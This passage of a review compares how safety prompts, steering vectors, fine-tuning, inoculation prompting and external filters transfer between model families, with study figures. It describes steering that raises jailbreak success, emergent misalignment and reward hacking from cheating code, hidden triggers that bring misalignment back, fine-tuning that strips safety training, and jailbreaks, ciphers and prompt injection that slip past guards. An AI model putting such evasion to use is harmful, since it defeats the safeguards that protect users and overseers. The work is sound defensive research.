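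Braun and colleagues also found a way to predict the problem. A steering vector is the average of many differences, one for each training question. When those differences mostly point the same way, the vector has larger effects and moves fewer questions in the wrong direction. When they point in many different directions, the average represents few of them well. A developer could check this on a new model before steering it. But the researchers tested the check only across behaviours in a single model, so it is unclear whether it predicts which models will respond to steering.

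### Effects on other behaviours

Steering can change behaviours the developer did not intend to change. Siu and colleagues tested for this with five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Their 18 datasets cover nine safety perspectives, including refusal, hallucination (making up facts or contradicting a given text), bias, sycophancy, reasoning and moral judgment.

Three of the methods, DIM, ACE and CAA, compute their vectors from mean differences. The other two, PCA and LAT, use the direction along which the recorded activations vary most. DIM and ACE remove the direction from the activations, while CAA, PCA and LAT add it.

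The researchers score each method on two measures. Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves on the behaviour it targets:

$$\text{Effectiveness} = \frac{1}{|P_{\text{main}}|}\sum_{d \in P_{\text{main}}} \frac{y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d}{1 - y_d}$$

Here $P_{\text{main}}$ is the group of datasets for the target behaviour, and $y_d$ and $y_d^{\text{steered}}$ are the scores (from 0 to 1) on dataset $d$ before and after steering. If steering raises a score from 0.6 to 0.7, it closes a quarter of the gap to a perfect score, so effectiveness is 0.25.

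Entanglement is the typical size of the changes on all the other datasets, $P_{\text{ood}}$:

$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{ood}}|}\sum_{d \in P_{\text{ood}}}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2}$$

The formula squares each change, so an accidental improvement raises entanglement as much as equal accidental damage. A high value means that steering has made the model's other behaviour less predictable, but not necessarily worse.

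Dividing effectiveness by entanglement gives a rough measure of how much a method achieves for its side effects. A negative ratio means that the target behaviour got worse. For steering against hallucination, the ratios were:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | −0.96 | 0.33 | 1.20 |
| CAA | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| DIM | −0.66 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| LAT | −0.31 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
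| PCA | −0.79 | 1.76 | 0.58 |

All five methods helped on Llama and Qwen, but four of the five made hallucination worse on Gemma. PCA worked best on Llama, and ACE worked best on Qwen. LAT came last on Llama and second on Qwen, while CAA did the reverse. A rule that required developers to use the method with the best published results would therefore require different methods depending on which model the researchers tested.

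Gemma could be steered under some conditions. DIM cut one type of hallucination on Gemma by 54.5% when Siu and colleagues applied it only to prompts whose activations passed a similarity test and dropped the limit on changes to harmless prompts.

The side effects were just as specific to the model. To measure political views, the researchers asked each model whether it agreed with left-leaning or right-leaning opinions, and compared its answers with and without steering. Steering against hallucination moved Llama's answers to the right and Gemma's to the left. The largest shifts were 25% to the right and 28% to the left, and answers shifted most without the limit on changes to harmless prompts. Testing only one of these models would not have shown which way the other would shift.

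Steering Llama against one type of hallucination also made it partly willing to answer harmful requests, more biased and worse at moral judgments, even when the researchers steered only selected prompts. Reasoning hardly changed under any kind of steering, so a developer who checked for side effects with an ordinary reasoning test would have missed nearly all of them.

Siu and colleagues also removed refusals to see which other behaviours changed. Moral judgment deteriorated badly on Llama but hardly at all on Qwen. The researchers did not try to increase refusals. Earlier research had found that pushing a model towards refusal makes it refuse everything, and their unsteered models already complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests. The benchmark therefore does not directly test steering as a defence against harmful requests, although this is probably the use that people writing a safety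 rule would have in mind.

### Steering that weakens safety training

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) measured how steering for unrelated traits affects a model's resistance to attack. They steered six models (Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5) towards traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness. They sent each model 100 harmful requests, either plain or inside one of two simple jailbreak templates. Steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the model, the trait and the attack.

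Without steering, Qwen2.5-14B complied with 4% of the plain harmful requests. Steering it towards self-awareness raised this to 42%, and combining the steering with a simple jailbreak raised it to 80%. One would not expect this from the trait's name. Steering towards cooperation with other AI systems, which sounds riskier, made models more resistant.

A steering vector's direction explains more of its effect on attack success than its name does. Li and colleagues found a direction associated with refusal in each model and measured how closely each steering vector lined up with it. Vectors that pointed against refusal raised attack success, while those that pointed along it lowered attack success but could also make the model refuse harmless requests. Under one of the jailbreaks, this overlap accounted for at least 85% of the variation in the vectors' effects in five of the six models, but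 only 2% in the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B.

Removing the overlap from a steering vector reduced the average disturbance to the model's safety by only 15% to 25% in the five larger models and by about 11% in Qwen2.5-3B, much less than expected if the overlap were the whole cause. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal may involve several directions, or that later layers restore some of what they had removed. The overlap therefore helps predict which vectors are dangerous, but removing it doesn't make them safe.

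The size of the disturbance also varied within the Qwen family. Under the same jailbreak, steering changed the attack success rate by an average of 1.4 points on the 3-billion-parameter model, 13.5 on the 7-billion, 20.6 on the 14-billion and 12.7 on the 32-billion. A developer who tested only the smallest model would have concluded that steering was harmless.

### Steering compared with prompting

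Given these risks, steering needs some advantage over telling the model what to do. Yang, Jiang and colleagues looked for one in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), using a benchmark called SteerScope. They compared 23 methods on the 2-billion and 9-billion-weight versions of Gemma 2. Nineteen act on activations, two use prompts and two train the model further. The researchers tried to make the model's answers express a chosen concept, using up to 500 concepts, and measured side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness, refusals and resistance to jailbreaks.

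None of the activation methods expressed the concepts more strongly than the better prompting method without also causing more side effects. On the smaller Gemma, A-PSR, one of the strongest activation methods, raised the concept score by 1.31 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.96 for prompting. But it lowered relevance, the score for answering the user's question, by 0.48, compared with 0.11 for prompting. The basic mean-difference method did worse than prompting on both scores, raising the concept score by 0.31 and lowering relevance by 0.27.

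Prompting also kept more of its effect in other languages. Yang and colleagues combined concept, relevance and fluency into one score and measured how much of each method's gain in English remained in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the smaller Gemma, prompting kept all of its gain, A-PSR kept 92% and the mean-difference method kept 46%.

These results are evidence against preferring steering in general, but they don't settle how useful it is for safety. Most of the concepts are unrelated to safety, and both models belong to the same family. The single-layer methods all steered at layer 20 in both models, which may not have been the best layer for each. The researchers acknowledge that steering has a practical advantage over prompting, because a developer can raise its strength gradually by changing a number. Prompts can also fail to transfer, as with the reminder that worked on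 Gemini but did nothing on Seed-OSS.

### Carrying a direction from one model to another

The strongest evidence that steering can transfer comes from experiments that translate a vector from one model into the internal coordinates of another. Surprisingly, these experiments show that a vector can be useful outside the network that produced it.

The linear map that Bonás and colleagues fitted between a smaller and a larger model, using only harmless requests, consists of a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$. Together these predict the larger model's activations from the smaller model's:

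$$A_R \approx W A_S + b$$

where $A_S$ is an activation in the source model and $A_R$ is the activation in the receiving model for the same input. Such activations have thousands of dimensions, so the researchers first reduced each model's to the 256 combinations that varied most. They fitted the map between these with a form of linear regression that discourages extreme values, and then expanded the result to the receiving model's full size.

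A steering vector summarises differences between activations, so the offset drops out. If two source activations are $A_1$ and $A_2$, the difference between their translations is

$$(W A_1 + b) - (W A_2 + b) = W(A_1 - A_2).$$

To translate a source direction $d_S$, the researchers therefore multiply it by $W$ and scale the result to length 1:

$$\hat{d}_R = \frac{W d_S}{\lVert W d_S \rVert}$$

The data used to fit the map contain no harmful requests. If a direction for harmful tool calls still works after translation, the two models must organise at least some of this information in similar ways. Bonás and colleagues report successful transfers to larger models, with up to 70 billion weights.

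However, translation saves less work than it seems to, because the researchers still had to run each receiving model on harmful scenarios to choose a layer and a strength. The layers did not correspond in any obvious way. For Llama, the direction came from layer 26 of 32 in the source model and went into layer 78 of 80 in the receiving model. For Ministral, it went from layer 21 of 34 to layer 20 of 40.

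Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, suggest that such maps might work because models that learn from the same data and split text into the same tokens may learn much the same features but arrange them differently. A linear map could then convert one arrangement into the other. The researchers fitted a map between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B on millions of tokens of ordinary text and used it to transfer a vector that controls refusal.

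The translated vector had about the same effect as one built in the receiving model, in both directions. On most of a set of multiple-choice tests, steering the larger model with a translated vector also gave results close to those from its own vector. The refusal result is encouraging, but it is based on only 15 responses at each steering strength, too few to rule out moderate differences. Bello and colleagues also note that a parallel study by Oozeer and colleagues got mixed or negative results with linear maps and relied mainly on a nonlinear one.

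Researchers may be able to find a map without running the models. A language model stores a list of numbers for each token, called an unembedding, which it uses to turn its final activations into a probability for that token. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) matched the unembeddings of 100,000 tokens in two models and fitted a linear map between them. Maps fitted this way could transfer steering vectors between different sizes of Llama 3, and between different sizes of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. The Llama vectors covered seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and hallucination, and the GPT-2 vectors reduced toxic language.

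Lee and colleagues chose these families after comparing how models arrange their tokens. Most Llama 3 and GPT-2 models closely resembled others in their family, but Gemma 2 models of different sizes did not resemble one another much. Bello and colleagues succeeded with Gemma 2, using a map fitted on activations, even though Lee's measure makes it look like a poor candidate for transfer. Models that look dissimilar on a simple check can therefore still be connected by a different kind of map.

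Every successful translation in these three studies was between models of the same family. Bonás and colleagues succeeded with three pairs of models, Bello and colleagues with one pair, and Lee and colleagues within the Llama 3 and GPT-2 families. Safety vectors were also copied directly within a family, between the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of one model. SteeringSafety offers some related support. It ranked methods by their ratio of effectiveness to entanglement, and the ranking was stable across three sizes of Qwen2.5 but differed between Qwen, Llama and Gemma.

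None of the three studies tried to transfer a vector between model families, such as from Llama to Qwen. Bello and colleagues see differences in how models split text into tokens as a major obstacle. Models from the same family split a sentence identically, so researchers can pair their activations token by token. Models from different families may split it differently, which makes it unclear which activations correspond.

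## Safety training and fine-tuning

Safety training changes a model's weights, so every copy of the model keeps it, and it needs no extra text or vector while the model runs. But a developer who switches to another model family usually has to repeat the training on the new model, and the result can be very different. In a 2026 experiment, the same training method cut dangerous advice by more than two thirds in a Qwen model and a Gemma model but had no effect on an OLMo model.

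### What a recipe fixes and what it inherits

A fine-tuning recipe specifies the training examples, the loss, the learning rate and the number of steps. The loss measures how far the model is from giving the answers in the examples. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_i$ is the answer the developer wants, and $p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to that answer. At each step, the training software moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the move.

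The same fine-tuning recipe can change one model a lot and another very little, because its effect depends on the probabilities each model starts with. Suppose two models train on the same one-word refusal. If one already gives that word a probability of 0.9, its loss is about 0.1 and the example hardly changes it. If the other gives it a probability of 0.01, its loss is about 4.6 and the example changes it a lot.

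These starting points depend on each developer's earlier training. Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) describe four models of similar size in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*. Meta filtered unsafe text out of Llama 3's pre-training data, then trained the model to refuse harmful requests without refusing borderline ones. Alibaba chose Qwen2.5's post-training data partly for safety. Google considered safety when it chose data for Gemma but described no separate safety training, and Mistral released its model without any. Llama responded safely to 94% of 330 harmful requests, Gemma to 92%, Qwen to 84% and Mistral to 55%. Further safety training therefore has far more unsafe behavior to correct in Mistral than in Llama.

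### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Training data often demonstrate a useful skill and a bad habit together. For example, programming solutions may be written in good Python but pass their tests by cheating, such as by writing the expected answer into the code. A model trained on these solutions tends to learn both, and may also start to behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

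Inoculation prompting is meant to let a model learn a skill from flawed answers without also learning the flaw. Two 2025 papers titled *Inoculation Prompting* introduced it, one by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues and the other by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues. The developer keeps the flawed answers in the training data but adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the flaw, for example by requesting code that works only on the given test. After training, the developer leaves the instruction out, and the model shows the flaw much less than it would after ordinary training on the same answers.

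Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both traits from ordinary training. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

One proposed explanation for inoculation is that asking for a trait in the training prompt makes the trait less surprising. Suppose the training answers are in Spanish and in capitals, but the prompt asks only for Spanish. The model already gives Spanish answers a high probability, so training does little to make it produce Spanish in general. Nothing in the prompt explains the capitals, so the model still has to learn them. In a test of this idea, a Qwen2.5 model first learned to associate the name Alice with capitals and the name Bob with Spanish. A prompt that relied on these associations worked as an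 inoculation after this training but not before it.

If this explanation is right, the method depends on how each model responds to the instruction. Wichers and colleagues used this to choose prompts, trying several on the untrained model and keeping the one that produced the most bad behaviour. In four experiments with Mixtral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, prompts that produced the behaviour more strongly also tended to suppress it better later, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90.

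The rule failed when Wichers and colleagues trained a Qwen 2 base model on programming solutions that cheated. None of their prompts made this model cheat before training, so they could not rank the prompts. They think the model had not yet learned to follow instructions. Even so, the prompts reduced cheating after training, and four prompts on unrelated subjects did much worse. Perhaps a prompt can make cheating less surprising without making it likely enough to appear in the model's answers. Either way, a developer of such a model would have to train it with each prompt to find out which worked best.

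Small changes in wording can also matter. In an experiment on flattery with Gemma 2B, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) chose three cases in which no prompt could reliably produce the bad trait. One model could not write in a cipher, one refused to produce hate speech, and one was a base model that followed instructions poorly. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods they tried in these cases. The hate speech result is a problem for developers because it shows that earlier safety training can stop inoculation from working. The more firmly a model refuses to show a trait, the less an instruction to show it can account for the trait in the training data.

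Anthropic has used inoculation prompting on its own models. Riché and colleagues cite a 75% to 90% reduction in emergent misalignment from cheating during Anthropic's reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own answers. This is better evidence of practical value than an experiment on a small model, but it comes from one developer's models, so it doesn't show whether the method would work as well on another family.

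### One recipe on three families

Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, ran the same recipe on Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-3.1-32B. They trained each model on 5,000 examples, with the same learning rate and one pass through the data. In the most thorough comparison, the bad examples gave reckless advice about extreme sports but also included some history of the sport, a harmless trait the researchers wanted the models to keep.

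They measured three things:

- Leakage is how dangerous the model's sports advice is when nothing in the prompt asks for danger. A judge model scores each answer, and the average runs from 0 (responsible) to 1 (likely to kill or seriously injure someone).
- The trigger rate is the share of misaligned answers to eight general questions, unrelated to sport, when the system prompt is the inoculation prompt or a close variant of it.
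- Retention is the share of sports answers that include some history.

The table compares training without an inoculation prompt, training with one, and training with one plus clean examples, which contain history but no reckless advice. Each figure is the average of three training runs.

| Measure and training | Qwen | Gemma | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage, no inoculation | 0.887 | 0.769 | 0.425 |
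| Leakage, plain inoculation | 0.285 | 0.194 | 0.424 |
| Leakage, inoculation and clean examples | 0.137 | 0.124 | 0.244 |
| Trigger rate, no inoculation | 54.2% | 38.7% | 1.7% |
| Trigger rate, plain inoculation | 43.9% | 28.7% | 13.9% |
| Trigger rate, inoculation and clean examples | 32.1% | 19.5% | 12.2% |
| Retention, no inoculation | 89.7% | 94.5% | 49.5% |
| Retention, plain inoculation | 19.3% | 14.3% | 25.8% |
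| Retention, inoculation and clean examples | 96.2% | 77.0% | 48.5% |

Plain inoculation greatly reduced leakage on Qwen and Gemma but left OLMo's unchanged. OLMo had picked up less of the recklessness, but adding clean examples lowered its leakage to 0.244, so there was still plenty to remove. Plain inoculation also made OLMo more likely to give misaligned answers to the general questions when the prompt asked for dangerous advice, raising the rate from 1.7% to 13.9%.

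One possible reason is that such prompts have less effect on OLMo. In another experiment, about cheating on how a task is scored, Africa and Holmes gave the models the inoculation prompt before any fine-tuning. About 12% of Qwen's and Gemma's answers to the general questions were misaligned, but none of OLMo's were. If the sports prompt also had no effect on OLMo at first, the reckless answers would have stayed surprising during training, which could explain the leakage. However, OLMo clearly did learn to connect the prompt with bad behaviour.

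Another possible explanation is that inoculation made OLMo safer with no system prompt but more dangerous with prompts that resemble the inoculation prompt in structure or contradict it. The researchers averaged leakage over six kinds of system prompt, including these, so the two effects could have offset each other and left the average unchanged.

Plain inoculation also had an unwanted side effect, which was that the models included history in fewer answers. The share fell from 89.7% to 19.3% on Qwen, from 94.5% to 14.3% on Gemma and from 49.5% to 25.8% on OLMo. History and recklessness always appeared together under the inoculation prompt, so the models apparently learned to produce both mainly under that prompt. Clean examples mostly solved this problem. They also lowered leakage further on all three models, although part of that improvement may come from the good advice in the clean examples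 rather than the inoculation.

In other experiments, inoculation was less effective on OLMo than on Qwen or Gemma, even with clean examples. When the training data taught models to cheat on how a task was scored, inoculation reduced leakage from 0.784 to 0.169 on Qwen and from 0.807 to 0.177 on Gemma, but only from 0.442 to 0.313 on OLMo. When the data taught them to write abusive replies to online posts, leakage fell slightly on Qwen and Gemma but more than doubled on OLMo, from 0.088 to 0.203. This second result is weaker evidence because the training made all three models write rather incoherently.

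Africa and Holmes try to remove the trigger by replacing the English prompt with a new token that users cannot type. They first teach an unchanged model what the token means, using about a thousand pairs of good and bad answers. They then use the token as the inoculation prompt and delete it before deployment. On the sports task, the trigger rate fell to 0.1% on Qwen, 5.6% on Gemma and 1.0% on OLMo. But with the token, OLMo lost much of the history in its answers about finance and medicine, where retention was 26.5% and 14.8%, compared with 47.2% and 54.7% for the English prompt with clean examples. Qwen and Gemma lost little or nothing.

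GRAFT, a rival method, directs what the model learns from bad examples into a separate set of weights, which the developer then deletes. On the sports task, it had the lowest leakage on all three models. It kept the history in 75.7% of OLMo's answers, compared with 48.8% for the new token, but in only 12.7% of Gemma's, compared with 89.2% for the new token. A developer who wanted to preserve useful behaviour would choose GRAFT for OLMo and the new token for Gemma.

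GRAFT also shows that a recipe's settings may not transfer. With the learning rate the recipe's developers had used, training broke down in every Gemma run. Africa and Holmes had to choose a separate rate for each model, and no rate they tried on Gemma kept the history in more than 19% of answers.

### Traits that come back

Inoculated models can still show the bad trait when given certain prompts. Tan and colleagues had noticed that a system prompt such as "You write insecure code" could bring out broad misalignment in models they had inoculated with a different prompt. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied this more systematically in *Conditional misalignment* and found that the inoculation prompt itself acts as a trigger, as do innocent prompts with a similar form, even if they mean the opposite. The problem was smaller but still present when the model trained on answers it had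 written itself or on examples that included reasoning.

Diluting bad data with good data, another common remedy, can leave misalignment that ordinary questions don't reveal. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked them general questions. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, no more than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. When the researchers asked the same questions but requested answers in a format that resembled computer code, the rates were much higher. With 20% insecure code in the training data, they were 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. With 90%, they were 25.0% and 43.3%.

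The other remedy is to train the model on good data afterwards. Models previously trained on insecure code could then pass the ordinary test questions, but they still misbehaved when the prompt contained hints of code, even after training on 10,000 good examples.

The trigger can be an everyday subject. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on a mix of poisonous fish recipes and harmless recipes for other dishes. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, 8.7% of the model's answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned, compared with none of its answers to a user bored on a road trip. A tester who did not know what was in the training data would have little reason to ask about fishing.

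A developer who measures the remaining misbehaviour only on ordinary questions would therefore overestimate how well all three remedies work. They may still be worth using, because they often remove the misbehaviour that appears without a trigger and reduce how often it appears with one.

How easily the trait returns after the same inoculation method also depends on the model. Africa and Holmes used an automated search, guided by the model's weights, to find system prompts that would make their models reckless again. In the models inoculated with the new token, the best prompts produced believable but dangerous sports advice in 71% of Gemma's answers, 42% of OLMo's and 4% of Qwen's. For financial advice the figures were 53%, 25% and 6%. These prompts look odd and often ask openly for bad advice, so the researchers expect an ordinary filter to catch them.

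### Fine-tuning that was never about safety

Many companies adapt downloadable models to their own work, which can weaken the developer's safety training. Taraghi and colleagues measured this effect by fine-tuning Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Gemma and Mistral models on harmless conversations. They used four methods that leave the original weights unchanged and train a small number of extra values. LoRA adds small matrices to the layers, and IA³ adds numbers that scale some of the activations. Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning train artificial tokens that go before the user's text.

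Across 235 fine-tuned models, the share of safe responses fell by an average of 2.58 points, which was not statistically significant, but the effect varied by fine-tuning method. IA³ preserved safety significantly better than both methods that add artificial tokens, and LoRA preserved it significantly better than P-Tuning. P-Tuning made models less safe on average in all 11 categories of harm, including fraud, malware and adult content.

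The differences between families were harder to establish. Only Gemma became significantly less safe on average, and in pairwise comparisons only Qwen and Gemma differed significantly. Qwen improved slightly and Llama changed little. Mistral's average change was not significant either, but its results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 14.8 points compared with 5.8 for Qwen. LoRA and IA³ often made Mistral safer while P-Tuning made it much less safe, and these changes partly cancelled out in the average.

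Taraghi and colleagues suggest that Gemma may be fragile because of which layers contain its neurons important for safety. Earlier research had found these neurons mainly in the first and last layers of Gemma, but in deeper layers of Llama 2 and Mistral. Taraghi and colleagues did not test this explanation.

A later Gemma model seemed much more resistant to a different kind of training. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to undo the safety training of four models by fine-tuning them on harmful questions and answers. Gemma 2 9B resisted best, and only one of the six methods worked on it. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different generations of Gemma and different data. But neither shows that Gemma models in general are fragile or robust under fine-tuning.

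The same researchers then tried to repair Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 with safety training, as a company might before using a model from an unknown source. On Llama, most methods reduced unsafe answers after the attacks that had done the most damage. The most effective was usually direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to favour a good answer over a bad one to the same question. But it noticeably lowered Llama's scores on general ability tests.

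Three of the six safety training methods used to repair Gemma made it give more unsafe answers when the attack had failed and the model was still safe, though they partly repaired the damage when the attack had succeeded. Llama also occasionally got worse after repair, including in versions that the attack had hardly affected. These results suggest that a model's state before safety training matters at least as much as its family. A rule requiring every company to give a downloaded model extra safety training could make some safe models less safe.

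### Training on what the model gets wrong

A company can also protect a model by adding safety examples to its own fine-tuning data. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied which examples work best in *DataRx*, using Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They sent each model a set of harmful requests and divided them into easy ones, which the model already refused, and hard ones, which it answered. They then fine-tuned the model on one group or the other, with the same refusal as the correct answer for every request. On all three models, the hard examples led to fewer successful attacks than the easy ones.

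This is some of the better evidence that a training principle can transfer between families. The examples may not transfer, because a request that is hard for Mistral may be easy for Llama, so the researchers had to test each model to find out what it got wrong.

Their method, DataRx, replaces the division into easy and hard with a score. It uses 100 refusals and 100 harmful answers to find the average activations for refusing and for complying, $C_r^l$ and $C_c^l$, at each layer $l$. For any request and answer $d$ with activations $h^l(d)$, the refusal score at that layer is

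$$s^l(d) = \cos\left(h^l(d), C_r^l\right) - \cos\left(h^l(d), C_c^l\right)$$

where the cosine measures how closely two lists of activations point in the same direction. DataRx calculates this for the safe answer in the dataset and for the answer that the model gives on its own, subtracts the second score from the first, and averages the difference over all the layers. It then selects the examples with the largest differences. Averaging over layers avoids having to choose the best layer for each model, which was a recurring difficulty with steering.

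The researchers tested DataRx with seven ordinary tasks, such as mathematics, translation and programming. They added one safety example for every 100 task examples, from one of two public datasets, BeaverTails and Aegis. These are the average attack success rates after fine-tuning:

| Safety examples | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| BeaverTails, chosen at random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
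| BeaverTails, chosen by DataRx | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| Aegis, chosen at random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, chosen by DataRx | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

DataRx helped on every model with both datasets, but adding random examples from BeaverTails made every model much less safe than adding no safety examples. A company that followed a rule to "include safety data in fine-tuning" could therefore triple the success rate of attacks on Llama.

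Part of DataRx's advantage over random selection comes from a simple filter that keeps only examples in which the answer refuses a harmful request. A fairer comparison is with a method that uses the same filter and then selects evenly across types of harm. DataRx beat that method by 9 to 14 points with BeaverTails but only 1 to 3 points with Aegis. DataRx's scoring seems to matter most when the dataset is poor.

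Mistral benefited most from DataRx but remained the least safe model. With Aegis, its attack success rate fell by 49 points to 30%, compared with drops of 16 points for Llama and 14 for Qwen. The safer models also tended to refuse more harmless requests, at least in the tests with mathematics data.

The results behind Mistral's average also varied widely by task. DataRx with Aegis cut the attack success rate from 77% to 3% when the model was fine-tuned on commonsense puzzles, but only from 82% to 68% when it was fine-tuned on programming. Someone who knew the model, the safety dataset and the selection method would still have needed to know the company's own training data to predict the result.

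## Filters and limits placed outside the model

A company that can't predict how a model will respond to a safety prompt, a steering vector or further training can put its safeguards in separate software. The software stays the same when the company changes models, so it should transfer more easily, which is one reason for proposals to make external controls mandatory. There is some evidence that such safeguards transfer. When researchers put one guard around five models in 2025, all five became safer, but the guard missed 41% of the unsafe reports written by one model and 61% of those written by another.

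### Limits on what an agent can do

A permission limit restricts the tools, data or actions available to an agent. An email assistant without access to the company's payment system can't make a payment, whichever model runs it and however an attacker words the request. Similarly, an agent restricted to a list of approved tools could not have chosen the malicious look-alike tools in MCP-SafetyBench, which most models chose more often when given a safety prompt.

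Even so, a permission limit relies on assumptions about the model. The assistant may still do harm with the access it has, for example by sending confidential files to the wrong person, and how often this happens depends on the model. The limit also works only if the model can't find a flaw in the software that enforces it, which becomes less certain as models get better at hacking.

In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a related kind of limit, written rules, on simulated household robots. They gave the robots 300 dangerous instructions, such as to start a fire, and disguised them with five kinds of jailbreak. One of the six guards, AgentSpec, checks each action against rules just before the robot carries it out. When GPT-4o planned the actions and the attack reworded the instructions to sound harmless, AgentSpec did not intervene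 at any point in 83% of runs. Harm occurred in 23% of runs, compared with 32% without a guard. A rule can stop any model from taking a particular action, but only if someone anticipated that action and wrote a rule against it.

Some attacks got past the guards but did no harm because the robot failed to carry out the plan. Even with no guard, attacks on the GPT-4o robot succeeded only 48% of the time. A more capable model might complete more of the dangerous plans, so more attacks could succeed despite the same guard. Wang and colleagues report broadly similar trends with DeepSeek-V3.2.

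### Filters on requests

An input filter is usually a classifier, a model that scores how likely a text is to be harmful. The deployer chooses a threshold and blocks every request that scores at or above it. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, put a classifier called Jev in front of a small Qwen2.5 model and blocked requests that scored 0.5 or more. The share of 720 harmful requests that got an answer fell from 73.2% to 2.4%. But refusals of 250 harmless requests, many chosen because they sound alarming, rose from 1.2% to 10.8%, and the blocked requests included a question about how to choke an opponent in judo.

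Jev's score depends only on the request, so it would have blocked the same 698 harmful requests in front of any model. Only 22 got through, so no model could have answered more than 3.1% of the set. None of the prompts, vectors or training methods in the earlier sections sets a cap on harmful answers that holds for every model.

The filter's effect still depends on the model. It was 71 percentage points on Qwen, but it would be zero on a model that already refused all 720 requests. Jev would still block 24 of the 250 harmless requests, so that model's users would have harmless requests blocked without any added protection.

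The 3.1% limit also applies only to these requests, and attackers can write new ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten classifiers on 1,445 prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 85.3% of all the prompts, but only 33.8% of the new ones, which did not come from public benchmarks.

An input filter must be able to interpret any request that the model behind it can interpret. If an attacker writes a request in a simple cipher that the filter can't decode, the request is dangerous only if the model can decode it. Replacing a weak model with a stronger one can therefore make an unchanged filter inadequate.

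Filters built for harmful text also work less well on attacks against agents. An instruction to forward a file contains nothing offensive, but it can be an attack if hidden in a web page. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Meta's classifier Llama Guard 3 caught 85% of a curated set of violations but only 54% of the malicious instructions in a test of agents that use tools. It wrongly blocked about 10% of harmless cases in each test.

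Other text in the prompt can change the filter's decision too. Many products look up documents and add them to the user's request. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five classifiers on 6,795 harmful requests with harmless Wikipedia passages added. The passages changed an average of 10.9% of the decisions, and 24% of those made by Llama Guard 4. Most of the changes were from right to wrong.

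### Filters on answers

An output filter reads text written by the model, so its accuracy can depend on how the model writes. Llama Guard 3 can give different safety scores to paraphrases of the same answer, according to *Guarding the Meaning* (2025). *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) compared nine classifiers on answers from ten models under attack. It measured accuracy with the F1 score:

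$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Here $P$ is the share of flagged answers that are harmful and $R$ is the share of harmful answers that the classifier flags. A perfect score is 100%. Llama Guard 3 scored 60.0% on answers from Llama 2 and 91.2% on answers from Starling. Another classifier, WildGuard, had scores that varied less across the ten models, from 80.0% to 94.5%.

The researchers suspect that a classifier generalises poorly if it was trained on only one model's answers. WildGuard's training set was more varied than Llama Guard's. But Llama Guard was trained on answers from Llama models, so their hypothesis doesn't explain why it did worst on Llama 2.

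Part of the reason may be the F1 score itself, which falls when harmful answers are rare. A classifier that catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones has an F1 score of 90% if half the answers are harmful. The same classifier scores 47% if only one in 20 is harmful. Llama 2 rarely complies with harmful requests, so classifiers could score badly on it for this reason alone.

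Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 classifiers on text from Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models, including versions altered to stop them refusing. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the researchers scored the reasoning and the final answers separately. These are the F1 scores for four of the classifiers:

| Classifier | Qwen3 reasoning | Gemma 4 reasoning | Qwen3 answers | Gemma 4 answers |
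|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 84.9% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 75.6% | 76.1% | 83.7% | 83.6% |
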